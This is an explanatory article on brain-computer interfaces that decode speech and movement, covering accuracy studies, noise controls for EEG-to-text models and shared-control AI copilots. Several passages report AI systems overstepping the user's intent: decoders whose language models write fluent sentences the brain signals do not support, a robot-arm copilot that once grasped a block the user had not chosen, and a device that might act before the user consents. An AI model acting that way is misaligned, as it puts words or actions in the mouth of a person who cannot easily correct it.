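Some of Ann's errors were obvious, as when "How is your cold" came out as "Your old". Others were good English, as when "You have no right to keep us here" became "You have no right to be out here".

*End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, 2026) describes a decoder built without a language model to save memory, computing power and time. A single network turned brain recordings from a participant with ALS directly into letters. It got 23.8% of the characters wrong, so its output would still need a lot of correction. Its most common mistake was putting the breaks between words in the wrong place. Even without a language model, such a network can learn from its training sentences which letters tend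 to follow one another.

### From one word in four wrong to fewer than one in a hundred

The figures in the table come from tests in which the participants tried to say sentences that appeared on a screen.

| Study | Participant | Electrodes used | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | T12, woman with ALS | 128 in the cortex | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
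| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | Ann, after a brainstem stroke | 253 on the brain's surface | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | T15, man with ALS | 256 in the cortex | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, 2026, with voice | T15 | 256 in the cortex | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
| The same study, silent | T15 | 256 in the cortex | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

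The largest improvement came in 2024, when Card, Wairagkar and colleagues trained T15's first decoder on 30 minutes of attempted speech (*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*). It got 0.44% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. The next day, after another 1.4 hours of training data, he could use 125,000 words with an error rate of 9.8%, which fell to 2.5% by the fifteenth session. The paper compares this with error rates of about 5% for smartphone dictation and 1 to 2% for people reading aloud. The researchers excluded T15's first attempt at live decoding from the results because he cried with joy when the right words appeared, and they paused so he and his family could celebrate.

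T15 did much better than T12 and had twice as many electrodes in the useful part of the cortex. Willett and colleagues estimated from T12's recordings that doubling the number of electrodes multiplies the error rate by about 0.57. That would lower T12's error rate from 23.8% to roughly 14%, so the extra electrodes probably explain only part of the difference. T15's newer system also used better training methods and a longer chain of language models. He attempted speech at about half T12's pace, and his disease had affected him differently. With one participant in each study, nobody can separate these causes.

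Ann's implant had a different advantage, which was its stability over time. Metzger and colleagues tested this by asking her to attempt 26 code words and four hand movements. After they stopped retraining the classifier, it still averaged 96.8% accuracy over 19 sessions, and accuracy remained high after a 61-day break. Surface electrodes don't pick out single neurons, which may make them less sensitive to small shifts in position. But distinguishing these 30 options is much easier than decoding free speech.

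If independent tests confirm it, Neuralink's preliminary 75 words a minute would be the fastest yet with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

### Nearly two years at home

Outside these tests, T15 has used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. His carers connect the equipment in about 20 minutes, and he uses it without a researcher present to talk to his family, write emails and work full-time. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with six or seven words a minute using his previous methods, a head-controlled mouse or a carer who could understand his speech.

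His best accuracy and speed figures come from different conditions. When he attempted to speak aloud, accuracy exceeded 99% at about 31 words a minute. He found this tiring, so he switched to mouthing words silently, which was faster but less accurate. The figure of 56 words a minute comes from everyday use, much of it silent.

T15 rated 92% of his sentences at home as at least mostly correct. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this figure includes sentences he had corrected himself. The system got 53.3% completely right without help. He fixed another 12.9% on the screen and rated 26.1% as mostly correct, by which he meant that roughly two-thirds or more of the words were right.

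These ratings suggest that the system is less accurate in conversation than in tests. His sentences averaged about 11 words. At the 3.5% error rate of his silent tests, about two-thirds of them should have been perfect, but he reported 53.3%. The comparison is rough because the decoder improved during the study and he sometimes ran several sentences together. The longest passage the system decoded correctly had 215 words, but the researchers also acknowledge that accuracy was less consistent in conversation than in structured sessions.

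The sentences that T15 rated "mostly correct" include "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". Only T15 knew which words were wrong, and he told the researchers that he pressed the wrong rating button less than 1% of the time.

Wires run through his skull to a cart of computers, so he can use the system only at home. Words normally appear within a quarter of a second, but the median wait for the final version of a sentence was 1.8 seconds with the newest decoder, almost all of it for the word search and the language models. For passages of 20 words or more, the median was 5.2 seconds.

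Simpler designs could shorten the wait. *Decoding the decoder* describes a network that converts brain activity to text more directly. It processed a test set of 880 sentences in 46 seconds, while a pipeline like that of Willett and colleagues took 562 seconds. But adding a rescoring step still made its words substantially more accurate, so developers have to give up some speed for accuracy.

### Decoding a voice instead of text

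A delay of several seconds makes it hard to interrupt or reassure someone, and text doesn't convey tone of voice. Some researchers therefore turn brain activity directly into sound.

Training a speech decoder for a person with paralysis is hard because there is no recording of the sounds they meant to make. Metzger and colleagues had another speaker or a text-to-speech program read the sentences Ann was trying to say, then used a speech model to convert the recordings into sequences of short sound units, of which there were 100 kinds. Ann's decoder learned to predict these units from her brain activity, and a second model turned them into audible speech. A third model could make this speech resemble her own voice, using a short recording from before her stroke.

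In 2025, Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues adapted this approach to produce speech while Ann was still attempting the sentence (*A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*). Their decoder works in 80-millisecond steps. According to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the decoder reached 47.5 words a minute with a 1,024-word vocabulary and 90.9 with a set of 50 phrases. With the larger vocabulary, the first sound came about 1.1 seconds after the system detected an attempt to speak. However, the test sentences had appeared in the training data about seven times each on average, so these results are weaker evidence about sentences Ann had never practised.

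T15 tested a faster version. In *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues turned signals from his 256 electrodes into sound almost immediately. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, a review, puts the delay below 10 milliseconds, short enough for him to hear his voice and adjust it as he speaks. He could change his intonation and sing short melodies. The system mostly stayed silent when he coughed or other people talked nearby.

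Direct synthesis relies less on a language model because there is so little time to use one. A text decoder can revise an earlier word at the end of the sentence, but by then a voice decoder has already played that word aloud. The voice decoder also isn't limited to a list of words, which Wairagkar considers an advantage. She told Scientific American that people communicate with interjections and other sounds that are in no vocabulary. T15 could produce "hmm", "ooh" and made-up words. The network still reflects some knowledge of language, because it has learned which sounds tend to follow one another in its training sentences.

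The synthesised voice is much harder to understand than the decoded text. Krywko reports in *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech* (2025) that listeners identified all of T15's synthesised sentences when choosing from six written options, but got 43.75% of the words wrong when transcribing them without options. The text decoder, using the same electrodes in the same man, got 2.5% of the words wrong.

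Direct synthesis leaves the listener to do some of the interpretation that a language model would otherwise do. If the man with the walking frame used it, his request for the walker might come out with a consonant somewhere between T and K. His carer could see a full glass beside him and fetch the walker, or ask him to repeat the word. The unclear sound would at least alert her to the problem, whereas the text decoder might print "water" with no indication that the word was uncertain. But a voice in which almost half the words are lost would be of little use over the phone with a stranger who can't see the glass.

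### Decoding without surgery

Many researchers are trying to decode language from outside the skull because most people will not accept brain surgery to type faster. EEG accounts for 503 of the 920 entries in the research database that Yang and colleagues compiled. The results are still far behind those of implants. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, describes EEG systems as limited in speed and practicality. The established EEG systems are spellers with flashing letters, which do not decode speech.

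Brain2Qwerty, which Jarod Lévy and colleagues at Meta described in February 2025, uses brain activity to decode what a person is typing. Thirty-five healthy volunteers memorised short sentences and typed them while the researchers recorded their brains with MEG or EEG. A neural network predicted the keystrokes, and a language model corrected the sequence. The system got an average of 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. For the best volunteers, the error rate with MEG was 19%.

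Khanday's decoder used no external language model and still had a lower error rate than Brain2Qwerty's MEG average, but the comparison is loose because Khanday's decoder used an implant and decoded speech. Brain2Qwerty's volunteers were moving their fingers, and it drew on brain activity that went with those movements, which a person with paralysed hands could only attempt. A successor meant for patients would have to work with attempted movements, produce text while the person is still typing, and work without a shielded room full of MEG equipment.

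Other non-invasive systems decode language that people are hearing or reading. These experiments are easier to run because the researchers know the words and their timing. But Yang and colleagues caution that picking the right sentence from a list, recovering its general meaning and transcribing its exact words require different tests, even though all three produce text. A system that is good at picking sentences from a list could still be useless for dictating an email.

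Weak signals also give the language model more influence over which word is chosen. Suppose an EEG cap picked up the man's attempt to say "walker", but the signals favoured it over "water" by only 1.2 to 1. Even with λ = 0.3, the system would print "water" with probability 0.67. Developers would have to lower λ below about 0.06 before "walker" became the more likely word, and with so little help from the language model, the rest of the sentence would probably be garbled. A decoder with poor signals can therefore produce fluent text only by relying heavily on the language model, so its developers need to test whether the text depends on the brain recording at all.

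## How can one tell whether a decoded message is what the person meant?

*NeuSpeech* (2024) describes a decoder that turns MEG recordings into Dutch sentences, and includes samples of its output. One, about fruity drinks at a party, matches the true sentence word for word. Another is about a skinny drunk who avoids a bouncer and has something to hide, but the true sentence was about a company celebrating its tenth anniversary. Both outputs are good Dutch, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which one to believe.

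The second sample is a decoder hallucination, fluent text that the recorded brain activity does not support. A language model can write such text from a weak signal or none. To judge whether a message is faithful, someone has to compare it with a sentence they already know or with what the system writes without brain signals, or ask the user whether it is right.

### Decoding sentences from noise

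In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) re-examined a well-known design for turning EEG into text. The recordings came from volunteers reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. One network processed the EEG for each word, and a pre-trained language model turned the result into a sentence.

Earlier researchers had reported good scores for this design, but they had tested it with teacher forcing. At each step, the testing program gave the model the correct preceding words, whatever the model itself had written. Developers often train language models this way, but in a test it reveals most of the sentence. After "a glass of", a language model can guess "water" without any EEG. A paralysed user cannot supply the correct words, because those are what the device is meant to decode.

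Jo and colleagues trained and tested the models on EEG, then on random numbers, and also trained them on one and tested them on the other. They scored the output with BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of its words that also occur in the correct sentence. With teacher forcing, the original language model scored 39.3 on EEG and 39.7 on random numbers. Without it, the scores fell to 13.7 and 14.2. Two other language models gave similar results, though one scored about a point higher on EEG than on random numbers.

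Without teacher forcing, the model's output for a lukewarm film review was "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The version trained on noise produced text about a graduate of the University of Virginia. These results mean that the earlier scores are no evidence that the models had found information about words in EEG. They do not prove that EEG contains no such information.

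### What later decoders did about it

*EEG-to-Text Translation* (2025) calls the lack of noise tests a crucial gap in the field. GLIM, a model from the same year, did not use teacher forcing, but when Wang, Wang and colleagues fed it pure noise in *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026), it still produced fluent sentences.

Their own system, SemKey, first estimates the sentence's topic, sentiment, length and predictability from the EEG, then uses these estimates and the EEG to guide a language model. Given noise, it produces gibberish, which a reader would at least notice. But it recovered only 2.71% of the content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) from real EEG, compared with 0.04% from noise. It did better on an easier task, in which a program matched its output to the right sentence out of 24 16% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. The system seems to get some information from the EEG,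 but far too little for a usable message.

Wang and colleagues also show how misleading BLEU can be. A sentence can earn points for common words even when its meaning is wrong. On the stricter version of their test, an older model that wrote the same sentence for every input scored 11.9, while SemKey scored 9.0.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, tested eight models on the same reading data and found no significant difference between their results on EEG and on noise. They suspected the data were partly to blame, because EEG drifts from day to day and no volunteer had read the same sentence in several sessions. So they had two people silently recall the same sentences up to 16 times. The best model's internal summary of the EEG had a correlation of 0.17 with a numerical summary of the sentence's meaning, compared with 0.07 for noise.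 But the text it produced from EEG was hardly better than the text it produced from noise, with BLEU-1 scores of 16.2 and 16.0. The team roughly estimated that matching the quality of machine translation would take about 700 repetitions of each sentence.

Results from fMRI studies have also been mixed. According to Yang and colleagues, when the developers of an influential 2023 decoder replaced its brain-based scores with random ones, its performance fell to chance. The decoder therefore needed the brain data, even though it also used a language model.

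Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, connected fMRI directly to a newer and larger language model. The model picked the right next word out of 100 options 42.86% of the time, but it still scored about 43% when they set all the brain data to zero. Hiding half of the preceding words during training was not enough to force the model to use the fMRI.

Some systems also receive other information, which makes the brain's contribution harder to isolate. *MindAlign* (2026) decodes inner speech from fMRI and a related image. In one participant, similarity in meaning scored 0.780 with real fMRI and 0.736 with random fMRI. The real recordings helped, but most of the score didn't depend on them. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) decodes keywords from EEG and has a language model build a sentence around them. Its results were much closer to those with the correct keywords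 than to those with random ones. But random keywords can push a language model towards the wrong sentence, so this comparison may exaggerate how much the EEG contributes.

### Clues outside the brain activity

A decoder can also appear to read minds by using clues unrelated to the brain. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, a system identified the correct item from pure noise 66.3% of the time. The noise had the same length as the original recordings, so the system could use length to identify the item. The researchers then cut all recordings to the same duration and made sure that no sentence appeared in both training and testing. After these changes, the system scored near chance on noise but still picked the right audio clip out of 1,464 in 44% of cases when given real MEG recordings.

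Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, found a subtler clue, the duration of each word. A widely copied MEG method takes a three-second window of the recording from the start of each word and gives the network all of a sentence's windows together. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the network can line up the part they share and work out how long each word lasted. This helps it identify the word, since "the" is much shorter than "television". A synthetic signal with no brain activity gave 22.0% accuracy, and real MEG gave 22.3%.

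When the network had to decode each window separately, accuracy on real MEG fell to 9.5%, but those predictions were more useful to a language model. The researchers tested this on 100 short sentences that a patient might say, using five recordings of each word.

| Input | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Brain recordings alone | 74.3% |
| Language model with noise | 97.1% |
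| Language model with shuffled recordings | 88.3% |
| Language model with the right recordings | 36.6% |

Noise and shuffled recordings made the output worse than the language model's own guesses, so comparing the full system only with noise would overstate how much the brain recordings helped. They reduced error by 37 percentage points compared with the language model alone, which is still a large contribution, and by about 60 compared with noise. The task was easier than real communication because the participant was listening to the words, the vocabulary had 92 of them, and the system was given the number of words and when each began. The same researchers also checked Brain2Qwerty, the typing decoder, and found that timing explained little of its performance.

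### Patients who cannot answer back

These controls matter most for people who have no other way to communicate. A locked-in person is awake but almost completely paralysed, and can usually still move their eyes. In a completely locked-in state, which ALS can cause, a person can no longer reliably move even their eyes.

In 2017, Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues reported in *PLOS Biology* that they had communicated with four such patients, two of them completely locked in and two entering that state. A cap measured blood oxygen in the brain with near-infrared light while the patients thought "yes" or "no". The team reported an accuracy above 70% on questions with known answers. They then asked questions that nobody else could answer, including whether one man would let his daughter marry her boyfriend. The device decoded his answer as "no" nine times out of ten.

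Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, where Birbaumer had also worked, re-analysed the data and found no evidence that the device could distinguish yes from no. In 2019, the German Research Foundation found Birbaumer and Chaudhary guilty of scientific misconduct. It concluded that the team had filmed only some of the sessions, had not adequately disclosed its analysis and had made false statements. *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper that December. Birbaumer stood by the results and took the foundation to court. The paper contains no reliable evidence of what the patients thought about the marriage.

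In 2022, Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues published a study in *Nature Communications* of a completely locked-in man with ALS. Surgeons had implanted two 64-electrode arrays in the movement areas of his brain. A computer played a tone whose pitch followed the firing rate of selected neurons, and he learned to raise the pitch for yes and lower it for no. He then chose about one letter a minute as the system read them out. He asked for goulash soup and sent his young son a loving message.

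The researchers checked his control by having him match tones chosen by the computer and copy set words before he spelled freely. They knew the right answers, so they could count his errors. His requests were also more specific than a string of yes and no answers. This makes the 2022 evidence much stronger, but it comes from one man, whose free spelling was intelligible on fewer than half of the days he tried. Given the earlier misconduct finding, an independent team should repeat the work before anyone relies on it for other patients.

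### Facilitated communication

The risk of mistaking a helper's words for a patient's is older than AI. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person who cannot speak, often someone with autism, while the person types. The method spread from Australia to the United States around 1990. People whom doctors had considered severely intellectually disabled began to produce fluent prose, and their families were overjoyed. Some of the messages accused relatives of sexual abuse.

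Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested the method in 1993 with 12 users and their facilitators at a centre in New York State. The user and the facilitator each looked at a picture that the other could not see. The two pictures sometimes differed. No user typed the name of a picture that only the user had seen, but several typed the name of the facilitator's picture. Most facilitators did not know that they were choosing the words.

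The same thing happened to Rom Houben, a Belgian whom doctors had wrongly believed unconscious for 23 years. Brain scans suggested that he was aware, and in 2009 newspapers reported messages he typed with a facilitator. When doctors showed him objects while the facilitator was out of the room, he could not name them with her help afterwards. He may have been aware, as the scans suggested, even though somebody else wrote the messages.

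Like the facilitator, a language model can turn a small or random change in the signal into an articulate sentence, and the people around the user may be just as eager to believe it.

### Tests to ask for

A sceptic can use tests from both literatures. Each test has a weakness, so a developer should report more than one.

| Test | How to do it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Noise input | Replace the brain signals with noise of the same length, and also run the language model alone | Noise may be so unfamiliar that the decoder fails for that reason |
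| Shuffled recordings | Pair each sentence with the user's brain activity from another sentence | Misses clues that survive the shuffling, such as equal sentence lengths |
| Private questions | Show the user something while carers and operators are out of the room, then ask about it | Requires many questions if accuracy is low |
| Copying set sentences | Ask the user to produce sentences that the decoder has no access to | Copying may be easier than composing |
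| Confidence check | Compare the system's stated confidence with its actual errors | An average can hide a group of confident mistakes |

Yang and colleagues identified the weakness in the first row. They consider a decoder's failure on noise weak evidence that it has learned anything about the brain. SemKey's gibberish on noise is therefore less persuasive than its above-chance score at matching sentences. Success on noise is much easier to interpret, because the decoder must be getting its answers from something other than brain activity.

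A test needs many private questions because a device can score well on a few by guessing. If it answers yes-or-no questions at random, it has a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, but only about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 35 out of 50 right, even though both scores are 70%. The tester should fix the number of questions in advance and report every session. Otherwise, they could stop after a lucky run or leave out bad sessions.

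Copying tests should include sentences that a language model is unlikely to predict. A decoder may reproduce "I would like some water" by predicting common phrases, but it would have trouble getting "The penguin owes me a ladder" right without the brain signals.

Confidence reports could spare the user from checking every word. Chen and colleagues suggest that assistants should state their confidence and ask for clarification when a signal is ambiguous. But *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The study used MEG recordings of people listening to speech. Its decoder scored 1,464 audio clips against the brain signals, then added a score for how well each clip fitted the preceding context. Adding context raised accuracy from 44% to 59%.

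Overall, the decoder's confidence seemed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones well. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 87% of the time. But when the brain signals alone had ranked the right clip between 21st and 50th, the decoder was less likely to be right when it was more confident. Its success rate fell from 1.37% in the least confident quarter of these cases to 0.55% in the most confident quarter.

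The decoder measures confidence by the gap between its two highest scores. In the paper's illustration, context lifts the right clip from 40th place to 7th, but it also widens the gap between the top two clips, both wrong, from 0.3 to 0.8, which makes the decoder more confident in its mistake. In 46.6% of the errors that remained, the right clip had started below 20th place.

Zhang and Liu address this by keeping the brain score and the context score separate, so that a second model can detect when they disagree. The decoder could then offer a shortlist for 74.5% of the recordings instead of 56.7%, and the list contained the right answer 92% of the time in both cases. A speech implant could do something similar by marking the words that came mainly from the language model.

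### When an implant gets old

A decoder that passes every test in its first year may fail them later. Chen and colleagues note that scarring around implanted electrodes weakens the signals they record over time. The man in the 2022 study later lost much of his ability to spell, and the researchers thought scar tissue was partly responsible.

Software can recover some of the signal lost when electrodes fail. Neighbouring neurons often fire in related ways, so a model trained while all the electrodes worked can estimate what a failed one would have recorded from the rest. The estimate still depends on what the brain is doing at that moment, so it recovers real information. When Neuralink's engineers restored Noland Arbaugh's cursor control after most of his electrodes had come loose, he could check the result by seeing whether the cursor went where he wanted.

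Decoding speech is riskier because the language model determines more of the words as the signal fades, while the sentences remain just as fluent. The decoder stops recovering words and starts making them up when the brain signals no longer affect which words appear. This can happen to one word before the rest. A failing decoder might still recover "Bring me my" from the signals but make up the last word.

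Before a patient reaches it, developers could look for the point where the full system stops doing better than the language model alone. While the implant is new, they could switch off more and more electrodes in saved recordings until this happens. Later, they could repeat the comparison every month on newly copied sentences. They should also track the phoneme error rate before the language model makes corrections. If that rate climbs while the final word error rate stays flat, the language model is correcting more of the implant's errors.

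Automatically retraining a decoder on everyday sentences is risky if the software treats its own uncorrected output as the right answer. An ageing decoder can then learn to reproduce the language model's guesses, and its measured accuracy would rise even as its output became less faithful to what the user meant. It is safer to retrain on sentences that the user has confirmed or copied.

### What the user can check

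T15, who uses his speech implant at home, can compare each sentence on the screen with what he was trying to say. The man who wanted his walker could shake his head when the decoder produced "water". Even a small movement is enough if it reaches the carer without going through the decoder. But users like these can still miss an error when they are tired, or let a wrong word pass because fixing it takes too long.

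A completely locked-in user has no separate way to confirm or reject a decoded message. A computer can read the message aloud to him, but he can only answer "no" through the same implant and perhaps the same faulty software.

Repeating the question helps, within limits. Suppose a message is as likely to be right as wrong, and the device decodes yes and no with 70% accuracy. One "yes" raises the chance that the message is right to 70%, and three in a row raise it to about 93%, which would still be too low for a decision about life support. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the decoder has drifted towards "yes", three "yes" answers are little more evidence than one. The carer should therefore mix in questions with known answers, and sometimes ask "Is this message wrong?" so that the person must give the opposite answer to express the same thing.

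## Who is speaking or acting when an AI completes the message or the movement?

A user who can check every word on the screen may still be approving a sentence that an AI wrote. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was an early public example. In November 2024 he became the third person to receive a Neuralink implant. On 27 April 2025 he announced on X that he was typing with his brain and would answer questions, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok drafted some of his answers.

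### Bradford Smith and his drafts

Smith imagines hand and jaw movements, and his implant's decoder turns the signals into cursor movements on his laptop, so that he can type, click and edit videos. Grok worked from text, as it would for anyone else. Nita Farahany, who co-wrote the proposal to bind brain-connected AI to fiduciary duties, said in a 2025 essay for CAFE that Grok turns Smith's thoughts into polished sentences, which wrongly suggests that the implant decoded speech.

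One of the first questions on X was what typing with Neuralink felt like. The reply said that Smith was "typing this straight from my brain" and compared his early cursor to a drunk mouse. Another user noticed the smooth phrasing and the long dash, which chatbots often use, according to t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt*, a German version of the original *MIT Technology Review* report. Smith then told the magazine that he had given Grok some text and asked it to write full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said.

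Smith had approved the reply, but its claim about typing straight from his brain was at best half true. Readers could easily have taken the fluent prose as evidence of how well the implant worked.

On another occasion the AI supplied the idea as well as the wording. A friend wanted gift suggestions for a girlfriend who loved horses, and Smith picked the option that proposed a bouquet of carrots. A synthetic voice, cloned from recordings of Smith made before he lost his voice, read it aloud. Smith told the magazine that the idea was creative and funny, Tangermann recounts in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*.

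Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington who studies the ethics of brain implants, described Smith's choice as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Smith can type each letter, which is slow but keeps the words his. He can keep up with a conversation if Grok expands a few notes into an answer, but that answer may contain a joke or an opinion he would not have come up with.

Smith has since used the implant for tasks that involve no drafting, such as steering a motorised webcam to follow his children around the house, as Jeffrey describes in *A Neuralink patient with ALS is using his brain implant*. Neuralink has meanwhile expanded Grok's role. In the "Hey Neuralink" prototype of October 2026, Grok controls the computer's whole operating system, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). The user so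 approves a goal without approving each step. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink tested the new features with one participant and published no detailed figures on how accurately the system recognises commands.

### Sharing control of a movement

An AI can complete a movement in much the same way as a sentence. In shared control, the user's decoded intention and an AI's prediction jointly determine the action. A simple version takes a weighted average of the two:

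v = (1 − α) v_user + α v_AI

Here v_user is the velocity decoded from the brain, v_AI is the velocity the AI recommends, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the AI's share. Suppose a woman has tea on her left and water on her right, and wants the tea. On its own, her weak signal would move the robot arm left at 2 cm a second. The AI predicts that she wants water and recommends 5 cm a second to the right. At α = 0.2, the arm moves left at 0.6 cm a second. At α = 0.5, it moves right at 1.5 cm a second, and she gets the water. The direction changes at α = 2/7, or about 0.29. A good AI would detect that she is pulling left and revise its prediction, but a weak signal gives it little evidence.

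Jonathan Kao's laboratory at UCLA tested an AI copilot with an EEG cap on four participants, three without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down (UCLA Samueli, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025). The paralysed man tried to move his left leg, his right leg or both. A neural network extracted features from the EEG, and a Kalman filter, which combines each noisy measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones, then produced a steadier movement.

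Scalp electrodes also pick up eye movements, so a decoder could rely on the user's gaze instead of brain activity. To prevent this, the team trained the network on prompts whose positions were unrelated to the requested movement. Afterwards, the team could not reliably recover the prompt's position from the network's internal state, which suggests the network was not relying on gaze.

In the first task, participants moved a cursor to one of eight targets and held it there for half a second. The cursor copilot was a small neural network trained by trial and error in practice runs. With its help, healthy participants reached targets at 2.1 times their unaided rate, and the paralysed man reached them at 3.9 times his, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

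For the robot arm, a camera and an image-recognition model located the blocks on a table and the crosses that marked their destinations. The participant steered the arm, and when it came within 2.54 cm of a block or a free cross, it automatically picked up or put down a block. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) gives the number of successful attempts to move one block to one cross.

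| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First healthy participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second healthy participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third healthy participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The copilot helped everyone, although the paralysed man still failed more than two-thirds of his single-block attempts. He did much better on a longer task with four blocks, which took him about six and a half minutes. According to the same review, he succeeded 93% of the time with the copilot and could not complete the task without it. The rules probably explain part of the difference, because a single-block attempt ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, while in the longer task he could pick up a misplaced block and try again.

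These figures come from people whose EEG suited the system. The team tested two more people with paraplegia for a day each, but did not continue with them because their attempted leg movements did not change the EEG clearly enough.

The copilot left the participant to choose the block, but the engineers decided how close the arm had to be before it grasped, and their rule could override a participant's choice. In some of the paralysed man's early trials, the software also scored each possible goal by its distance and by the direction he was steering. Once, the arm failed to pick up the correct block and took a wrong one, which he had not chosen in any ordinary sense, although he had steered the arm.

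### When a movement feels like one's own

Neuralink admits that none of the engineers who write its speech software has an implant, so they cannot feel whether a design is good, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. Researchers who study the sense of agency, a person's experience of causing an action, therefore ask the users. In one influential theory, this experience arises when the brain's prediction of a movement's outcome matches what the person then sees and feels.

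In 2022, Andrea Serino and colleagues tested this with a man paralysed in all four limbs who had 96 electrodes in his motor cortex. He attempted one of four hand movements, such as closing his hand. The system decoded the attempt and moved his real hand by stimulating the muscles electrically. At the same time, he saw a virtual hand, placed over his hidden real one, move. In some trials the researchers reversed what he felt, what he saw or both, so that the hand opened when the decoder had detected an attempt to close it. After each trial they asked him whether he had generated the movement.

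He consistently said yes when both kinds of feedback were right and no when both were wrong. When they conflicted, his answers varied, and knowing which one was wrong barely helped to predict them. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, reanalyzed those conflicting trials and found that his answer depended partly on where a slow rhythm in his motor cortex was in its cycle about a quarter of a second before the hand moved. EEG recordings from healthy volunteers also linked rhythms before a movement to the sense of agency. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that two equally accurate movements can feel different because of the state the brain was in beforehand.

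Help from a machine can also produce a feeling of control. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Evans, Gale and colleagues showed volunteers feedback that differed from their decoded brain activity. This usually weakened their sense of agency, but when the feedback corrected a poorly controlled action, it remained strong and could even increase with the size of the correction. *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with a robotic hand in which people felt less agency when they had less control.

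A good copilot might therefore make users feel more in control while the AI does more of the work. This is pleasant and may well make the device easier to live with, but it also makes asking users "Did you do that?" a poor way to measure how much they contributed.

Nancy Smith, by contrast, says in Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025) that when she played an on-screen piano through a brain implant, the keys seemed to hit themselves without her thinking about it. A car crash in 2008 had paralysed her from the neck down, and she later joined a trial led by Richard Andersen at Caltech. She had electrodes in her motor cortex and in her posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning. When she imagined playing the piano, the device played simple tunes such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star".

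Andersen says the system detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to. If he is right, the piano played the notes she meant to play, but too early for them to feel like hers. Her experience is harder to interpret because the tune was familiar, and people often play a well-known melody without thinking about each note. But she said the device seemed to know the tune, and most pianists would not describe playing from habit that way.

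In unpublished work, Synchron has found a similar signal. Its device can detect that a user is about to select the wrong option on a screen, slightly before the user is aware of the mistake. Automatic correction would save time, but the device would be acting on a decision the user has not yet consciously made. Tom Oxley, Synchron's chief executive, asks whether a feature might one day act for users without their consent.

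Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, describes AI as a dial between agency and speed. He wonders whether people who give up some control will feel that an action is disembodied or begin to feel that they had wanted it all along. Nancy Smith's experience with the piano is an example of the first feeling, and psychologists have often seen the second in experiments without BCIs.

### Words and choices that people adopt

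In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In a few trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected at most about a quarter of these swaps. Some justified their choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

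People care little about a choice between strangers' faces, so Hall and colleagues later tested moral opinions. They asked 160 people how much they agreed with moral statements, secretly reversed the meaning of two, and then asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

Andreas Lind, working with Hall and Johansson, applied the idea to speech in 2014. Participants named colours aloud while wearing headphones. Sometimes they said one colour but heard a recording of their own voice saying another. When the recording was well timed, they missed two-thirds of the substitutions, and for 85% of the undetected substitutions they felt they had said the substituted word themselves. The task used single words under time pressure, so it was very different from conversation. But it suggests that people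 partly learn what they have said by listening to it, which matters for someone whose implant speaks in a copy of their own voice.

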